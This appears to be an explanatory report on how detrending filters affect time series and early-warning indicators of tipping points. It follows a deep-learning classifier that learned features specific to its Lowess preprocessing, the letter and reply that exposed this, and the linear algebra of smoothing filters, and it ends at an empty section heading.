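# When a classifier learns the preprocessing filter instead of the phenomenon

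## What is detrending, and why is it done before training a classifier?

Scientists usually preprocess raw measurements before feeding them into a statistical model, for example by filtering, rescaling, cropping or compressing them. Detrending is one of the most common preprocessing steps for a time series, a sequence of measurements of one quantity over time, such as a city's monthly mean temperature. The analyst estimates the slow drift in the series (its trend) and subtracts that estimate, keeping the faster fluctuations for study. Detrending is an old method that takes little computation, and it is routine in many fields. But it alters the data in ways that can matter a good deal when the data are then fed into a neural network.

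### What the subtraction leaves

A fifty-year record of monthly temperatures, with the yearly cycle already removed, might warm by about a degree overall while single months vary by a degree or two. Replacing each month with an average of its neighbours, weighted towards the nearest ones, gives a smooth curve that rises slowly through the middle of the scatter. Subtracting this curve from the record leaves the residual series, which varies around zero. In this series, a month counts as warm if it was warm for its time, whether it falls in the first decade or the last. The subtraction removes the long warming, but also part of any run of warm years long enough to raise the curve.

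The smoother determines how far the curve bends. A Gaussian filter averages neighbouring points with bell-shaped weights, and its bandwidth sets the width of the bell. The 2017 analysis *Observed trends in the magnitude and persistence of monthly temperature variability* used a default bandwidth of ten years, then repeated the work with bandwidths from half a year to thirty years to test how much the choice mattered. A Lowess filter fits a weighted straight line to the neighbours of each point, and its span is the share of the series used in each fit. Some analysts subtract a single straight line instead.

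To describe the fluctuations themselves, most of this field starts from the AR(1) process (first-order autoregressive process), a random series in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous value plus fresh noise:

x(t) = ρ x(t−1) + noise

With ρ = 0.5 and no further noise, a disturbance of 8 units shrinks to 4 at the next step, then to 2, then to 1. The lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between neighbouring values of the series, and for an AR(1) process it equals ρ. Values k steps apart have a correlation of ρᵏ, so for ρ = 0.5 the correlation is 0.5 at one step, 0.25 at two, 0.125 at three and about 0.03 at five. If the fresh noise has variance 1, the series has variance 1/(1−ρ²), which is 1.33 for ρ = 0.5 and 5.26 for ρ = 0.9. A series with a high ρ wanders further from its mean and takes longer to return.

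### Tipping points and critical slowing down

Recovery time matters because it tends to lengthen before certain kinds of collapse. A tipping point is a threshold at which a slowly forced system shifts to different behaviour. People use the term for many things, but here it means a local bifurcation, the point at which a steady state loses its stability as some outside condition changes. Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) use it the same way in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*.

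Three kinds of local bifurcation recur in this report. In a fold bifurcation, a stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish, so the system jumps to a distant state. For example, slowly increasing grazing can suddenly wipe out most of a pasture. In a Hopf bifurcation, a steady state gives way to oscillation. In a transcritical bifurcation, two steady states meet and exchange stability, and the system usually changes smoothly. For example, the disease-free state becomes unstable when each case of a disease begins to infect more than one other person on average.

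Before all three, the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. In *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012) picture the system's state as sitting in a basin whose sides flatten as the threshold approaches. The flatter the sides, the longer the state takes to return to the bottom after a disturbance.

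The link to the AR(1) process is direct. Close to a steady state, and with small noise, a deviation decays at some restoring rate α. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, set out the standard result that measuring such a system at regular intervals Δ yields an AR(1) process with

ρ = e^(−αΔ)

As the restoring rate falls to zero, ρ rises to 1. With measurements one time unit apart, a rate of 0.69 gives ρ = 0.5, a rate of 0.1 gives about 0.90, and a rate of 0.01 gives 0.99. The variance also grows, because disturbances accumulate faster than the system can damp them. So an observer could, in principle, use ρ and the variance to anticipate a loss of stability in a lake or an ice sheet without knowing its mechanism.

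Lag-1 autocorrelation usually rises before a bifurcation, but not always. In a predator–prey model that Bury and colleagues simulated, it fell before the Hopf bifurcation because the system had begun to oscillate. According to a 2023 article, *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, autocorrelation rises if the emerging oscillation completes less than a quarter of a cycle between measurements, and falls if it completes more. Variance can mislead for a different reason, since it also rises when the outside noise gets stronger and the system's own recovery has not changed.

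### Why warning indicators need detrended data

The traditional method slides a window along the record, computes the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation inside each window, and checks whether they rise. The usual summary is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if the values always rise and −1 if they always fall.

Both statistics assume that the series fluctuates around a constant mean, and a trend breaks that assumption. Suppose the series is the sum of an AR(1) process with ρ = 0.5 and a total variance of 1, and a straight trend that climbs by R units across a long window. The trend adds about R²/12 to the variance. It adds almost the same amount to the covariance between neighbouring points, because the trend's values at those points are nearly equal.

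| Climb of the trend across the window | Measured variance | Measured lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.88 |

The recovery rate is the same in every row. A trend of constant slope would raise both indicators equally in every window, so they would be high but flat. But if the trend steepens over time, each successive window corresponds to a lower row of the table, and both indicators rise as they would before a tipping point. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, list such trends among the sources of spurious warnings, and detrending is the standard way to prevent such warnings.

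The defence matters most for systems that change without tipping, which are common. In *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, a review of work on epidemics, Southall, Brett and colleagues (2021) report that indicators that are very good at distinguishing an approaching transition from a steady state can perform poorly at distinguishing it from a series that is merely changing. Where the slowing down is real and strong, detrending may make little difference. In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) simulated a harvested resource for 1,000 time steps, ending just past its collapse, and analysed only the part before the collapse. Kendall's τ for the trend in autocorrelation was 0.944 with a Gaussian filter and 0.911 without it.

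A filter can also remove too much. With a narrow bandwidth, the smooth curve follows the fluctuations themselves, so subtracting it removes them along with the trend. The slowest fluctuations go first, which is a problem because critical slowing down adds slow fluctuations. Dakos and colleagues warn against filtering out the slow dynamics of interest, and Lenton and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, a bandwidth that neither over-fits the data nor filters out its low frequencies.

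That rule leaves a lot to judgement. Lenton and colleagues tried it on a Greenland ice-core record of 132 points, leading up to an abrupt warming near the end of the last ice age. Autocorrelation rose before the warming at some settings, but fell with bandwidths below 10, and with bandwidths above 50 if the sliding window covered at least half the series. In a longer Antarctic record, autocorrelation rose with bandwidths up to 70 and fell beyond that, but the researchers could rule out the wide settings by eye because the smoothed curve no longer followed the trend. For diseases in decline, there may be no good setting. Southall and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which small smoothing windows removed the fluctuations and large ones left the trend in place, even when the disease was changing slowly.

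The detrending method matters as well as its strength. Differencing, which subtracts the previous value from each value, removes a straight trend, but it also changes the lag-1 autocorrelation of an AR(1) process with ρ = 0.5 from 0.5 to −0.25. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes consider differencing less suitable for early warning because of this kind of distortion.

In *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems*, Smith, Morr and colleagues (2026) point out the more basic difficulty that analysts normally don't know the true moving centre around which a system fluctuates. Analysts subtract an estimate of it, and errors in that estimate can bias the measured recovery rate in complicated ways. The researchers simulated a system with and without a seasonal cycle. Three common methods of removing the cycle shifted the estimated recovery rate away from its value in the version without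 the cycle.

Researchers can check a traditional indicator simply by changing the filter and recalculating, which is why Du Plessis and colleagues recommend trying several detrending methods. The formula for lag-1 autocorrelation stays the same whichever filter is used, but a neural network learns its formula from the filtered training data, so the filter can affect the formula itself.

### Training on prepared data

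A neural classifier takes in a series and returns a probability for each of several classes. It has a very large number of adjustable weights, and to set them, researchers need many examples whose class they already know. Records of real tipping points are scarce, so researchers simulate null series, in which conditions stay fixed, and forced series, in which conditions move steadily towards a tipping point. Bury and colleagues built their classifier this way, with one class for each of the three bifurcations and a fourth for series that never reach one.

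Training starts from random weights. The network assigns class probabilities to each example in a batch, and a loss function turns its errors into a number. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, which is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 2.30 for 0.1. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the average loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

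Training tends to strengthen a network's response to any feature that lowers the loss, whether the feature comes from the physics of the system or from how the data were prepared. *Optimal sampling of spatial patterns improves deep learning-based early warning signals* (2024) describes a case in which the task was to tell sudden transitions from smooth ones using a sequence of snapshots of spatial patterns. Because the snapshots were evenly spaced in time, sudden transitions produced bigger jumps between consecutive snapshots near the tipping point, and a straight line could separate most of the examples using only the sizes of those jumps. A network could therefore score well while learning little about the transitions. Its rule would also depend on the external driver changing at a constant rate, which a real driver may not do.

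The article suggests detrending as one possible remedy. Detrending before training can remove an easy clue to the class and push the network towards learning the dynamics, a benefit unrelated to variance or autocorrelation. The older reason for detrending also applies to classifiers. Bauch and Anand, in *Reply to Dablander and Bury* (2022), argue that detrending should help any classifier pick up the information in fluctuations around a slowly changing equilibrium. According to *Data-driven Seasonal Climate Predictions via Variational Inference and Transformers* (2025), standardising climate data, which there includes detrending, also makes training faster and more stable, though it can add or remove information.

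Some studies keep the trends in their data. *Applications of machine learning to predict seasonal precipitation for East Africa* (2024) did so, noting that results may depend on how the trends are removed. Du Plessis and colleagues see a case for keeping the trend when a system changes too fast to stay near equilibrium, and they want researchers to benchmark networks across different preprocessing procedures. Furtado, Molina and colleagues, in *Setting the Standard* (2026), present case studies in climate prediction in which the same model made different predictions when the data were preprocessed differently.

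A network is ordinarily tested on held-out examples, which are set aside from the same prepared dataset as the training examples. *Supervised learning* (Smidl, 2023) describes the usual division into three sets. The training set is used to fit the weights, a validation set helps choose settings such as the number of neurons, and the test set stays unused until the end. A network that has simply memorised its training examples will do badly on the test set, but the test may not expose a network that has learned the wrong thing in some other way.

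Testing on held-out data is much weaker against anything that the training and test examples share, which usually includes preprocessing. *Training LSTM-neural networks on early warning signals of declining cooperation*, a 2020 study of simulated cooperation games, went beyond a simple split and generated new series with other population sizes and starting conditions. It detrended and scaled them exactly as it had the training data. This is correct by normal standards, since a model should receive inputs in the form it was built for. But if the filter leaves a mark that helps to tell the classes apart, that mark is also in the test series and raises the score.

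## What happened when the tipping-point classifier was given differently filtered data?

Bury and colleagues wanted a single classifier that would work on ice cores, seabed sediments and heated tubes without training on data from those systems, so they trained it only on simulations. They detrended all 700,000 simulated series with the same Lowess filter. Eleven months after their paper appeared, Bury co-wrote a short letter, *Deep learning for tipping points* (Dablander and Bury, 2022), which tested the classifier on a random series that was not heading for a tipping point. Without detrending, the classifier predicted a tipping point. After a Gaussian filter, its prediction was very uncertain, and after the Lowess filter, it correctly predicted no tipping point.

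### A library of random systems

The case for training on simulations rests on a mathematical simplification. Close to a bifurcation, a system with many variables behaves like a system with only one or two, and each type of bifurcation has a standard equation called its normal form. For the fold it is

dx/dt = μ − x²

and for the transcritical bifurcation it is

dx/dt = μx − x²

Here x is the state of the system, μ is the outside condition, and the bifurcation is at μ = 0. In the fold, the stable state is x = √μ and a small disturbance decays at the rate 2√μ. That rate is 2 at μ = 1, 0.2 at μ = 0.01, and zero at the bifurcation. In the transcritical case, the stable state is x = μ and the rate is μ. The Hopf bifurcation needs a second variable, because one variable obeying such an equation cannot oscillate.

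Bury and colleagues reasoned that a large enough library of random systems would contain, somewhere, the behaviour of any real system nearing one of these thresholds. They also expected a network to tell the three types apart, which variance and autocorrelation cannot do. Their argument concerns terms that the AR(1) approximation leaves out. If ε is a small deviation from the fold's stable state, the normal form gives

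dε/dt = −2√μ ε − ε²

Far from the bifurcation, the first term dominates and the deviations behave much like an AR(1) process. Near it, the first term shrinks, the noise pushes the state further out, and the second term starts to matter. That term is always negative, so it speeds the return from above and slows the return from below, which makes the fluctuations lopsided.

The same algebra for the transcritical bifurcation gives −με − ε², which matches the fold's equation when the two recovery rates are equal. So, at least in the normal forms, lopsidedness cannot distinguish these two types, but the way the recovery rate changes over time can. If μ falls steadily, the recovery rate falls in a straight line before a transcritical bifurcation and increasingly steeply before a fold. A network would have to detect such differences from short, noisy records.

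All three normal forms belong to the family of two-variable systems with terms up to the third degree, so the researchers drew their random systems from that family. Each variable's rate of change was a sum of ten terms, from a constant to cubic terms such as x²y. The researchers drew the coefficients from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, set half of them to zero, and made the cubic ones negative to make solutions less likely to grow without bound.

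They then ran each system for 10,000 steps and discarded any that did not settle to a steady state. For the rest, they used a program called AUTO-07P to vary each nonzero coefficient between −5 and 5 and look for bifurcations.

Each bifurcation yielded one null and one forced simulation, both with noise. In the forced simulation, one coefficient changed linearly from its original value to the bifurcation point. The null simulations made up the fourth class.

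The researchers varied how often they sampled each simulation, from one to ten points per unit of time. The sampling rate changes the autocorrelation even when the physics stays the same. A system with a restoring rate of 1 has a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.37 at one point per time unit and about 0.90 at ten. With a fixed sampling rate, the simulations would have given the network a narrower range of autocorrelations than real records contain.

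Noise often tipped a simulated system before it reached the bifurcation, and a jump in the middle of a series would have revealed the answer. Bury and colleagues therefore ran a program that detects abrupt changes and kept only the points before the jump. They simulated 700 points to obtain 500, and 1,700 to obtain 1,500, and discarded systems that jumped too early to leave a full series. Four days after the paper, they put the resulting 500,000 series of 500 points and 200,000 series of 1,500 points online with their labels.

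### One filter and twenty networks

Every series then went through the same two steps. The first was a Lowess filter with a span of 0.2, so each straight-line fit used 100 neighbouring points in the short series and 300 in the long ones.

The second step divided each residual by the average absolute value of the residuals in its series. For example, residuals of 0.02, −0.01, 0.03 and −0.02 have an average absolute value of 0.02, so they become 1, −0.5, 1.5 and −1. Without this step, a network trained on simulations with tiny fluctuations could hardly handle a sediment record in very different units. The division also removes the overall size of the fluctuations, so a network can use a change in variance within a series but not whether the variance is high overall.

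The network had two main parts, a convolutional layer and an LSTM (long short-term memory) layer. The convolutional layer detects local patterns in short stretches of the series. The LSTM layer processes the convolutional layer's outputs in order and keeps a running state, so it can combine patterns that are far apart. Bury and colleagues tried three other designs, but this one had the best precision and recall.

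A user will rarely have exactly 500 or 1,500 points, so the researchers replaced random stretches of the training series with zeros. One version had zeros at both ends, which trained the networks to handle the middle of a record. The other had zeros only at the start, which kept the final approach to the bifurcation. For each series length, they trained ten networks on each version and averaged the output of all twenty.

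Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between networks. All of these networks had trained on series from the same filter, so averaging could not remove any error they shared as a result.

The researchers held out 1% of each dataset for testing, or 5,000 short series and 2,000 long ones. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predictions of a class that are right) with recall (the share of that class's members that the classifier finds). The classifier scored 84.2% on the short series and 88.2% on the long ones. Guessing at random among four equally common classes would score about 25%.

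These are good scores for a four-way choice from noisy residuals, and they show that the networks had learned something that generalizes to unseen random systems. But the test series had gone through the same Lowess filter, so the scores could not show whether the networks relied on artifacts the filter left in the data.

### Which filter the other test data received

The researchers then ran a much harder test, using three mathematical models and three sets of real measurements from outside the library. One model describes a harvested population that collapses, and another describes a consumer and its food supply. The third couples a childhood disease to public opinion about its vaccine, and the researchers tested the classifier separately on public opinion and on the number of infectious people.

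The first set of measurements came from Mediterranean sediment cores, which record eight ancient episodes when deep water lost its oxygen. The second came from a laboratory tube containing an electrically heated mesh. As the voltage rises, heat and sound begin to reinforce each other, and a loud, steady oscillation starts in the tube. The third set covered seven abrupt changes in the Earth's past climate.

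In each case the researchers compared the classifier with the trend in variance and the trend in lag-1 autocorrelation, measured by Kendall's τ.

| Test data | Filter | Classifier against the two indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Harvested population (fold) | Lowess, span 0.2 | Much better than both |
| Consumer and food supply (Hopf) | Lowess, span 0.2 | Much better than both |
| Consumer and food supply (transcritical) | Lowess, span 0.2 | Much better than both |
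| Vaccine opinion (transcritical) | Lowess, span 0.2 | Much better than both |
| Number of infectious people (transcritical) | Lowess, span 0.2 | All three little better than chance |
| Heated tube (Hopf) | Lowess, span 0.2 | Much better than both |
| Mediterranean sediments | Gaussian, bandwidth 900 years | Much better than both |
| Past climate changes | Gaussian, bandwidth set for each record | Level with autocorrelation, better than variance |

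The original paper already contained two filter mismatches, because Bury and colleagues prepared the sediment and climate records with the Gaussian filters that earlier researchers had used for each. Anyone comparing a new method with older results would be tempted to do the same.

The mismatch in filtering did no obvious harm. The classifier did far better than the other two methods on the sediments, where the Gaussian bandwidth was about a tenth of the 10,000 years under study. It only matched autocorrelation on the climate records, but seven transitions are too few to attribute that to the filter. When the researchers gave all three methods an earlier stretch of each record, from 60% to 80% of the way to the transition, the classifier did best on the climate records too.

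This comparison could miss a serious fault, though, because it used the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve plots the share of forced series that a method correctly flags against the share of null series that it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold varies. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen forced series scores higher than a randomly chosen null series. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance.

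Suppose that with the right filter, the classifier gives every null series a 0.1 probability of a coming transition and every forced series 0.7, and that the wrong filter raises these to 0.6 and 0.9. The area under the curve is 1 in both cases, because every forced series ranks above every null series. But with the wrong filter, someone who treats any probability above 0.5 as a warning would get a false alarm from every null series. A person with a single lake record couldn't notice the problem, because they would have nothing to rank it against.

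The researchers also counted which class the network favoured most often among the forced series, where some kind of bifurcation is the right answer. The classifier usually named the correct type. Its weakest result was for the heated tube, where it favoured the Hopf bifurcation only slightly more often than the fold. The tube data had received the same Lowess filter as the training data, so a filter mismatch can't explain that result. The researchers suggested that they had thinned out the measurements too much when fitting them into the network.

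In the sediment and climate tests, the null series were AR(1) processes fitted to the first fifth of each record. Dablander and Bury later used the same kind of series in their letter and examined the classifier's probabilities directly.

Bury and colleagues acknowledged that they had not analysed whether the network used the higher-order terms or mainly "some other features in the data". They proposed testing whether it could distinguish two kinds of Hopf bifurcation, one smooth and one abrupt, whose equations differ in the cubic term. That test would have addressed the mathematical theory behind the classifier, but it would not have revealed a dependence on the filter if every series had again gone through Lowess.

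The gap mattered because the researchers meant the classifier for general use, and people who work on lakes, ice sheets or epidemics prepare their data in different ways. In the University of Waterloo's announcement of the work, *Applied mathematicians using artificial intelligence to reveal climate-change tipping points*, senior author Chris Bauch said the method "could raise red flags when we're close to a dangerous tipping point".

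### One random series, three preparations

Dablander and Bury simulated 500 points of an AR(1) process with ρ = 0.5, matching the length of the shorter training series. The process was stationary, meaning its mean, variance and autocorrelation stayed constant. It showed no slowing down, so the classifier should have predicted no bifurcation.

The classifier first received the series without detrending. This would be sensible in a traditional analysis, because the series has no trend to remove and filtering can only remove some of the fluctuations. The classifier indicated that the series was approaching a fold or transcritical bifurcation.

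Next they applied a Gaussian filter with a bandwidth of 0.20. This helped, but the classifier remained very uncertain about whether a bifurcation was coming. Finally, they applied a Lowess filter with a span of 0.20, as in training, and the classifier gave the right answer.

The researchers wrote the simulated process themselves and kept it the same each time, changing only the data preparation, so the change in the classifier's answer must have come from the preparation. This comparison is cleaner than the sediment and climate tests, where the classifier faced a new filter and a new natural system at the same time, and nobody knows exactly what process produced the records.

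The errors were also false alarms. The classifier produced a warning from plain noise with a short memory, and the warning included a type of bifurcation, which a user might take as a sign that it had found something specific. A classifier that defaulted to "no bifurcation" on unfamiliar data would miss some collapses but would not raise false alarms there.

A result from a single random series could be a fluke, and testing each filter at only one setting also makes the comparison uncertain. A Lowess span of 0.20 and a Gaussian bandwidth of 0.20 measure different things, so they don't produce the same smoothing. If the filters differ in strength, the classifier might be responding to how much slow variation remains rather than to the type of filter.

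Dablander and Bury varied the autocorrelation of the process, the span of the Lowess filter and the bandwidth of the Gaussian filter, with 100 repetitions. Series with an autocorrelation close to 1 were harder to classify because they fluctuate slowly even when no tipping point is near.

This small experiment tests one trained classifier on one family of null series, and it checks for false alarms but not for missed tipping points. It therefore does not estimate how often the classifier would be wrong on real records processed with a different filter. A change in the classifier's answer also does not show, by itself, which feature the network had learned.

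Dablander and Bury worded their conclusion cautiously, and their experiment supports the subtitle of their letter, "Preprocessing matters". The finding is still substantial for users, because the classifier could give the wrong answer when the data are filtered differently from its training data, even if the filter would be a defensible choice for measuring variance or autocorrelation.

### What the reply conceded

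Bauch and Anand, the original paper's two senior authors, published a reply on the same day as the letter. They did not dispute the result, and called the letter a valuable clarification that the classifier needs series that have been detrended, which is different from needing series without a trend. The AR(1) series had no trend to begin with, but until it was filtered it was unlike the series the networks had trained on.

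They then went further than the letter's hedged conclusion, writing in their reply that the algorithm had learned both the generic features of bifurcations and features "specific to the choice of detrending filter". This is a significant concession from two people who had helped to design and build the classifier. But the one-page reply contains no new experiment, so the claim rests on their knowledge of the method rather than on further evidence. They didn't identify the filter-specific features or estimate how much of the classifier's accuracy depended on them.

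Their wording also allows that the original result was partly right. If the networks had learned only the filter, they could hardly have separated forced from null series in the sediment cores, which had been filtered differently. More plausibly, they learned both real signs of approaching bifurcations and what a prepared series looks like.

Bauch and Anand compare the problem to the single-pixel attack on image classifiers, in which changing one pixel of a photograph can make a network label a cat as a dog. A person would still see a cat in the altered photograph, and would still see no trend in the AR(1) series. They argue that in both cases the network has learned features of its training set that the programmer neither intended nor knew about, and that these features become apparent when the input differs slightly from the training data.

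The comparison with the pixel attack shows how much a network's criteria can differ from a person's, but the filter problem is more worrying in practice. An attacker changes a pixel to cause a mistake, while a scientist who picks a Gaussian filter is following a standard method and wants the right answer. The filter also alters the whole series rather than one point, so it is less obvious that the network is wrong to respond at all. Some of the slow variation that one filter leaves behind and another removes might be evidence of a real loss of stability.

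They also suggest that people expect robustness because they anthropomorphise these networks, perhaps assuming that artificial networks work like biological ones. That may explain the surprise, but the original paper also gave readers reason to expect the classifier to tolerate a change of filter, even if they didn't anthropomorphise it. The paper offered the classifier as a tool for systems it had never trained on, and compared it directly with indicators that accept residuals from any reasonable filter.

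The reply says that all deep learning algorithms share this weakness and recommends using the same filter for training, testing and application. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, a later study, trained networks on 300,000 simulated examples to predict where a tipping point lies. It used the original preparation again, applying a Lowess filter with a span of 0.2 and dividing each residual by the average absolute value.

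## What traces does a smoothing filter leave in a time series?

Both filters in Dablander and Bury's letter changed the random series, even though it had no trend. We can use basic linear algebra to work out roughly what each filter did and whether they differed in strength as well as type.

### The smoother as a matrix

Write the n values of a series as a column x. A linear smoother estimates the trend at each time as a weighted sum of these values, so a square table of weights, S, describes it completely. Row t of S holds the weights for the trend at time t. The estimated trend is Sx, and the residual series is

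r = x − Sx = (I − S)x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a series unchanged. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the original series. For an AR(1) process, its entry for times i and j is the variance multiplied by ρ to the power |i − j|. The standard rule for linear transformations then gives the covariance of the residuals:

(I − S) Σ (I − S)ᵀ

The superscript T means that rows and columns swap places. In this formula, Σ comes from the process and S from the filter, so the correlations in a residual series always reflect both.

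A very small filter shows the effect most clearly. Subtract from each value the plain average of itself and its two neighbours:

r(t) = ⅔ x(t) − ⅓ x(t−1) − ⅓ x(t+1)

If the series is pure noise of variance 1, in which no value is related to any other, the residual variance is 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3. Neighbouring residuals share two raw values, which gives them a covariance of −4/9 and therefore a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.67. Residuals two steps apart have a correlation of +0.17. The filter created all of this correlation. Detrending filters average over many more points, which makes the effect at lag 1 much weaker but spreads it over many more lags.

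The subtraction also permanently removes some information. If the weights in each row sum to 1, the smoother reproduces any constant exactly, so the residuals of a constant series are all zero. A filter that fits straight lines also reproduces any straight line exactly, again leaving residuals of zero. Neither a person nor a network can then work out the series' original level or slope from the residuals alone.

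### How much of each wave survives

Any series is a sum of waves of different lengths, from slow swings that last for most of the record to flickers that last two steps. Away from the ends of a series, a symmetric smoother leaves the length and timing of a wave alone and only changes its height. If the smoother gives weight w(k) to the neighbour k steps away, it multiplies a wave of f cycles per step by

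H(f) = Σ w(k) cos(2πfk)

with the sum running over the neighbours on both sides. Engineers call H the transfer function. For a slow wave, the cosine stays near 1 across the whole window, so H is near 1 and the smooth curve follows the wave. For a fast wave, the peaks and troughs inside the window cancel and H is near 0. Subtracting the smooth curve multiplies each wave by 1 − H(f), and its variance by the square of that. So detrending removes slow variation and keeps fast variation, with the weights deciding where the one gives way to the other.

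### Two ways of choosing the weights

Cleveland and Devlin (1988) trace smoothing by local fitting to work on evenly spaced time series in 1931. The Lowess version, from Cleveland (1979), performs a local fit for each point in turn.

1. Take the nearest neighbours, as many as the span dictates. A span of 0.2 on 500 points means 100 neighbours, about 50 on each side.
2. Weight them by distance. With u as the distance divided by the distance to the furthest neighbour, the usual tricube weight is (1 − |u|³)³, in the notation of Fukuyama. With a furthest neighbour 50 steps away, the weights at 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps are 0.98, 0.82, 0.48 and 0.12.
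3. Fit a straight line to the neighbours by weighted least squares, and take the line's height at the point as the trend there.
4. Optionally, reduce the weights of points that lie far from the curve and fit again.

The Python statistics library statsmodels runs three rounds of this last step by default, according to its documentation. A point whose residual exceeds six times the median absolute residual gets a weight of zero. For normally distributed noise, that limit is about four standard deviations, and a point two standard deviations out keeps about 57% of its weight. These robust rounds make the filter nonlinear because the weights depend on the data. The residuals of two series added together are no longer the sum of their separate residuals, so a fixed matrix S only approximates the filter. The approximation is good when the noise has few outliers, since few points then lose much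 weight.

In the middle of an evenly spaced series, the neighbours lie symmetrically around the point being smoothed, so the slope of the fitted line doesn't affect its height at that point. Lowess then reduces to a weighted moving average. The Gaussian filter is also a weighted moving average, in which a neighbour k steps away has a weight proportional to exp(−k²/2s²), where s is the standard deviation in steps. So the two filters differ there only in the shape and width of their weights.

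The widths are easy to get wrong. ewstools' *API*, the documentation of a Python package for computing early warning signals, gives a default of 0.2 for both the Lowess span and the Gaussian bandwidth. It defines the bandwidth so that the quartiles of the Gaussian kernel lie a quarter of a bandwidth either side of the centre. This convention comes from an older function in the statistical language R, described in R Documentation's *Kernel Regression Smoother*. In *Inquiry about bandwidth rescaling in Ksmooth*, a message to an R mailing list, a user confused by the convention reports that the function gave different estimates from supposedly equivalent functions at the same bandwidth.

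In a 500-point series, a bandwidth of 0.20 covers 100 points, which puts the Gaussian filter's quartiles 25 points from the centre. The quartiles of a normal curve lie 0.674 standard deviations from its centre, so the filter's standard deviation s is about 37 points. The tricube weights for a span of 0.20 have a standard deviation of only about 19 points. The Gaussian filter is therefore nearly twice as wide, so its trend is stiffer and leaves more slow variation in the residuals. The values in the table come from the transfer functions and apply to points in the middle of the series, without robust rounds.

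| Length of the wave, in points | Height left by Gaussian, bandwidth 0.20 | Height left by Lowess, span 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16% | 4% |
| 200 | 49% | 17% |
| 150 | 70% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |
| 50 | 100% | 108% |

The last entry is correct. The transfer function of the tricube weights dips slightly below zero for waves of about 50 points, so the smooth curve has peaks where the wave has troughs, and subtracting it makes the wave taller. A Gaussian filter never does this because its transfer function, exp(−2π²s²f²), is always positive. The two filters' transfer functions therefore differ in shape as well as in cut-off. The Lowess filter halves the height of waves about 106 points long, and the Gaussian filter would need a bandwidth of about 0.11 to do the same.

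### What the filter takes from an AR(1) process

How much a series loses depends on how much of its variance is slow. For an AR(1) process, the answer comes from its spectrum, which gives the variance at each frequency. Rearranging the definition, x(t) − ρx(t−1) equals fresh noise. The operation on the left multiplies the variance of a wave of frequency f by 1 − 2ρ cos(2πf) + ρ². Fresh noise of variance 1 has the same variance at every frequency, so the spectrum of x must be

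1 / (1 − 2ρ cos(2πf) + ρ²)

for f between −½ and ½. At f = 0 this is 1/(1−ρ)², or 4 for ρ = 0.5, 100 for ρ = 0.9 and 2,500 for ρ = 0.98. As ρ rises, the variance piles up at the slow end, a change that Dakos and colleagues list among the warning signs of a transition under the name of spectral reddening.

Suppose an ideal filter removes every wave longer than 100 points and leaves every shorter one untouched. No real filter has so sharp an edge, but this one keeps the sums simple. Its cut-off is c = 0.01 cycles per step. Integrating the spectrum from −c to c and dividing by the total variance gives the share that the filter removes:

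share removed = (2/π) arctan[ ((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)) tan(πc) ]

For ρ = 0.9 the fraction (1+ρ)/(1−ρ) is 19 and tan(πc) is 0.0314. Their product is 0.597, its arctangent is 0.538, and the share is 0.34.

| ρ | Variance before | Share removed | Variance after | Lag-1 autocorrelation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 6% | 1.25 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 34% | 3.46 | 0.85 |
| 0.98 | 25.25 | 80% | 5.00 | 0.90 |

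The filter has the largest effect on the series closest to losing stability. Variance rises 19-fold from the first row to the last before filtering, but only fourfold after. The filter also lowers the autocorrelation, so a system with ρ = 0.98 appears to have ρ = 0.90 and to recover about five times faster than it does. Both columns still rise, so the warning remains, but it is much weaker, by an amount that depends on the filter.

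The same calculation applies to the series in the letter, which had ρ = 0.5, with the real transfer functions in place of the ideal cut-off. If the Gaussian filter there followed the definition now in the ewstools documentation, it removed about 4% of the variance, and the Lowess filter removed about 6%. The lag-1 autocorrelation would be about 0.48 after the Gaussian filter and 0.47 after the Lowess filter, so the traditional indicators would be nearly the same for both. But the loss is concentrated in the slow waves. In waves 200 points long, the Gaussian residuals have nearly nine times the variance of the Lowess residuals.

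The classifier's answers improved from no filter to Gaussian to Lowess, the same order in which the slow variation fell. The strength of the filter may therefore explain the improvement, but its shape changed too, and three preparations of one process aren't enough to separate the two effects.

### Correlations that the process never had

An AR(1) process with positive ρ has positive correlations at every lag, fading towards zero, but after detrending, its residuals have some negative correlations. The autocovariances of a series, summed over all lags, positive and negative, equal its spectrum at f = 0. Detrending sets that value to zero because the smoother reproduces a constant exactly. The correlations of the residuals must therefore sum to zero, so negative correlations at longer lags must offset the strongly positive ones that remain at short lags.

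With ρ = 0.9 and the ideal cut-off, values 25 steps apart have a correlation of 0.07 before filtering and about −0.24 after it. The filter makes high stretches in the residuals tend to have low stretches about 25 steps away, because the trend curve would have risen to follow a long run of high values.

That rhythm can look like a real cycle. A random walk is the limit of the AR(1) process at ρ = 1, and its spectrum falls roughly as 1/f², with no characteristic wavelength. Subtracting the Gaussian-smoothed series multiplies this spectrum by (1 − H)², which is close to zero for slow waves and close to 1 for fast ones, so the product peaks in between. For a bandwidth of 0.20 on 500 points, the peak lies at waves of about 147 points. Someone who saw only the residuals might well conclude that the system swings with a period of roughly 150 steps, but changing the bandwidth would change that period.

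### The ends of a series

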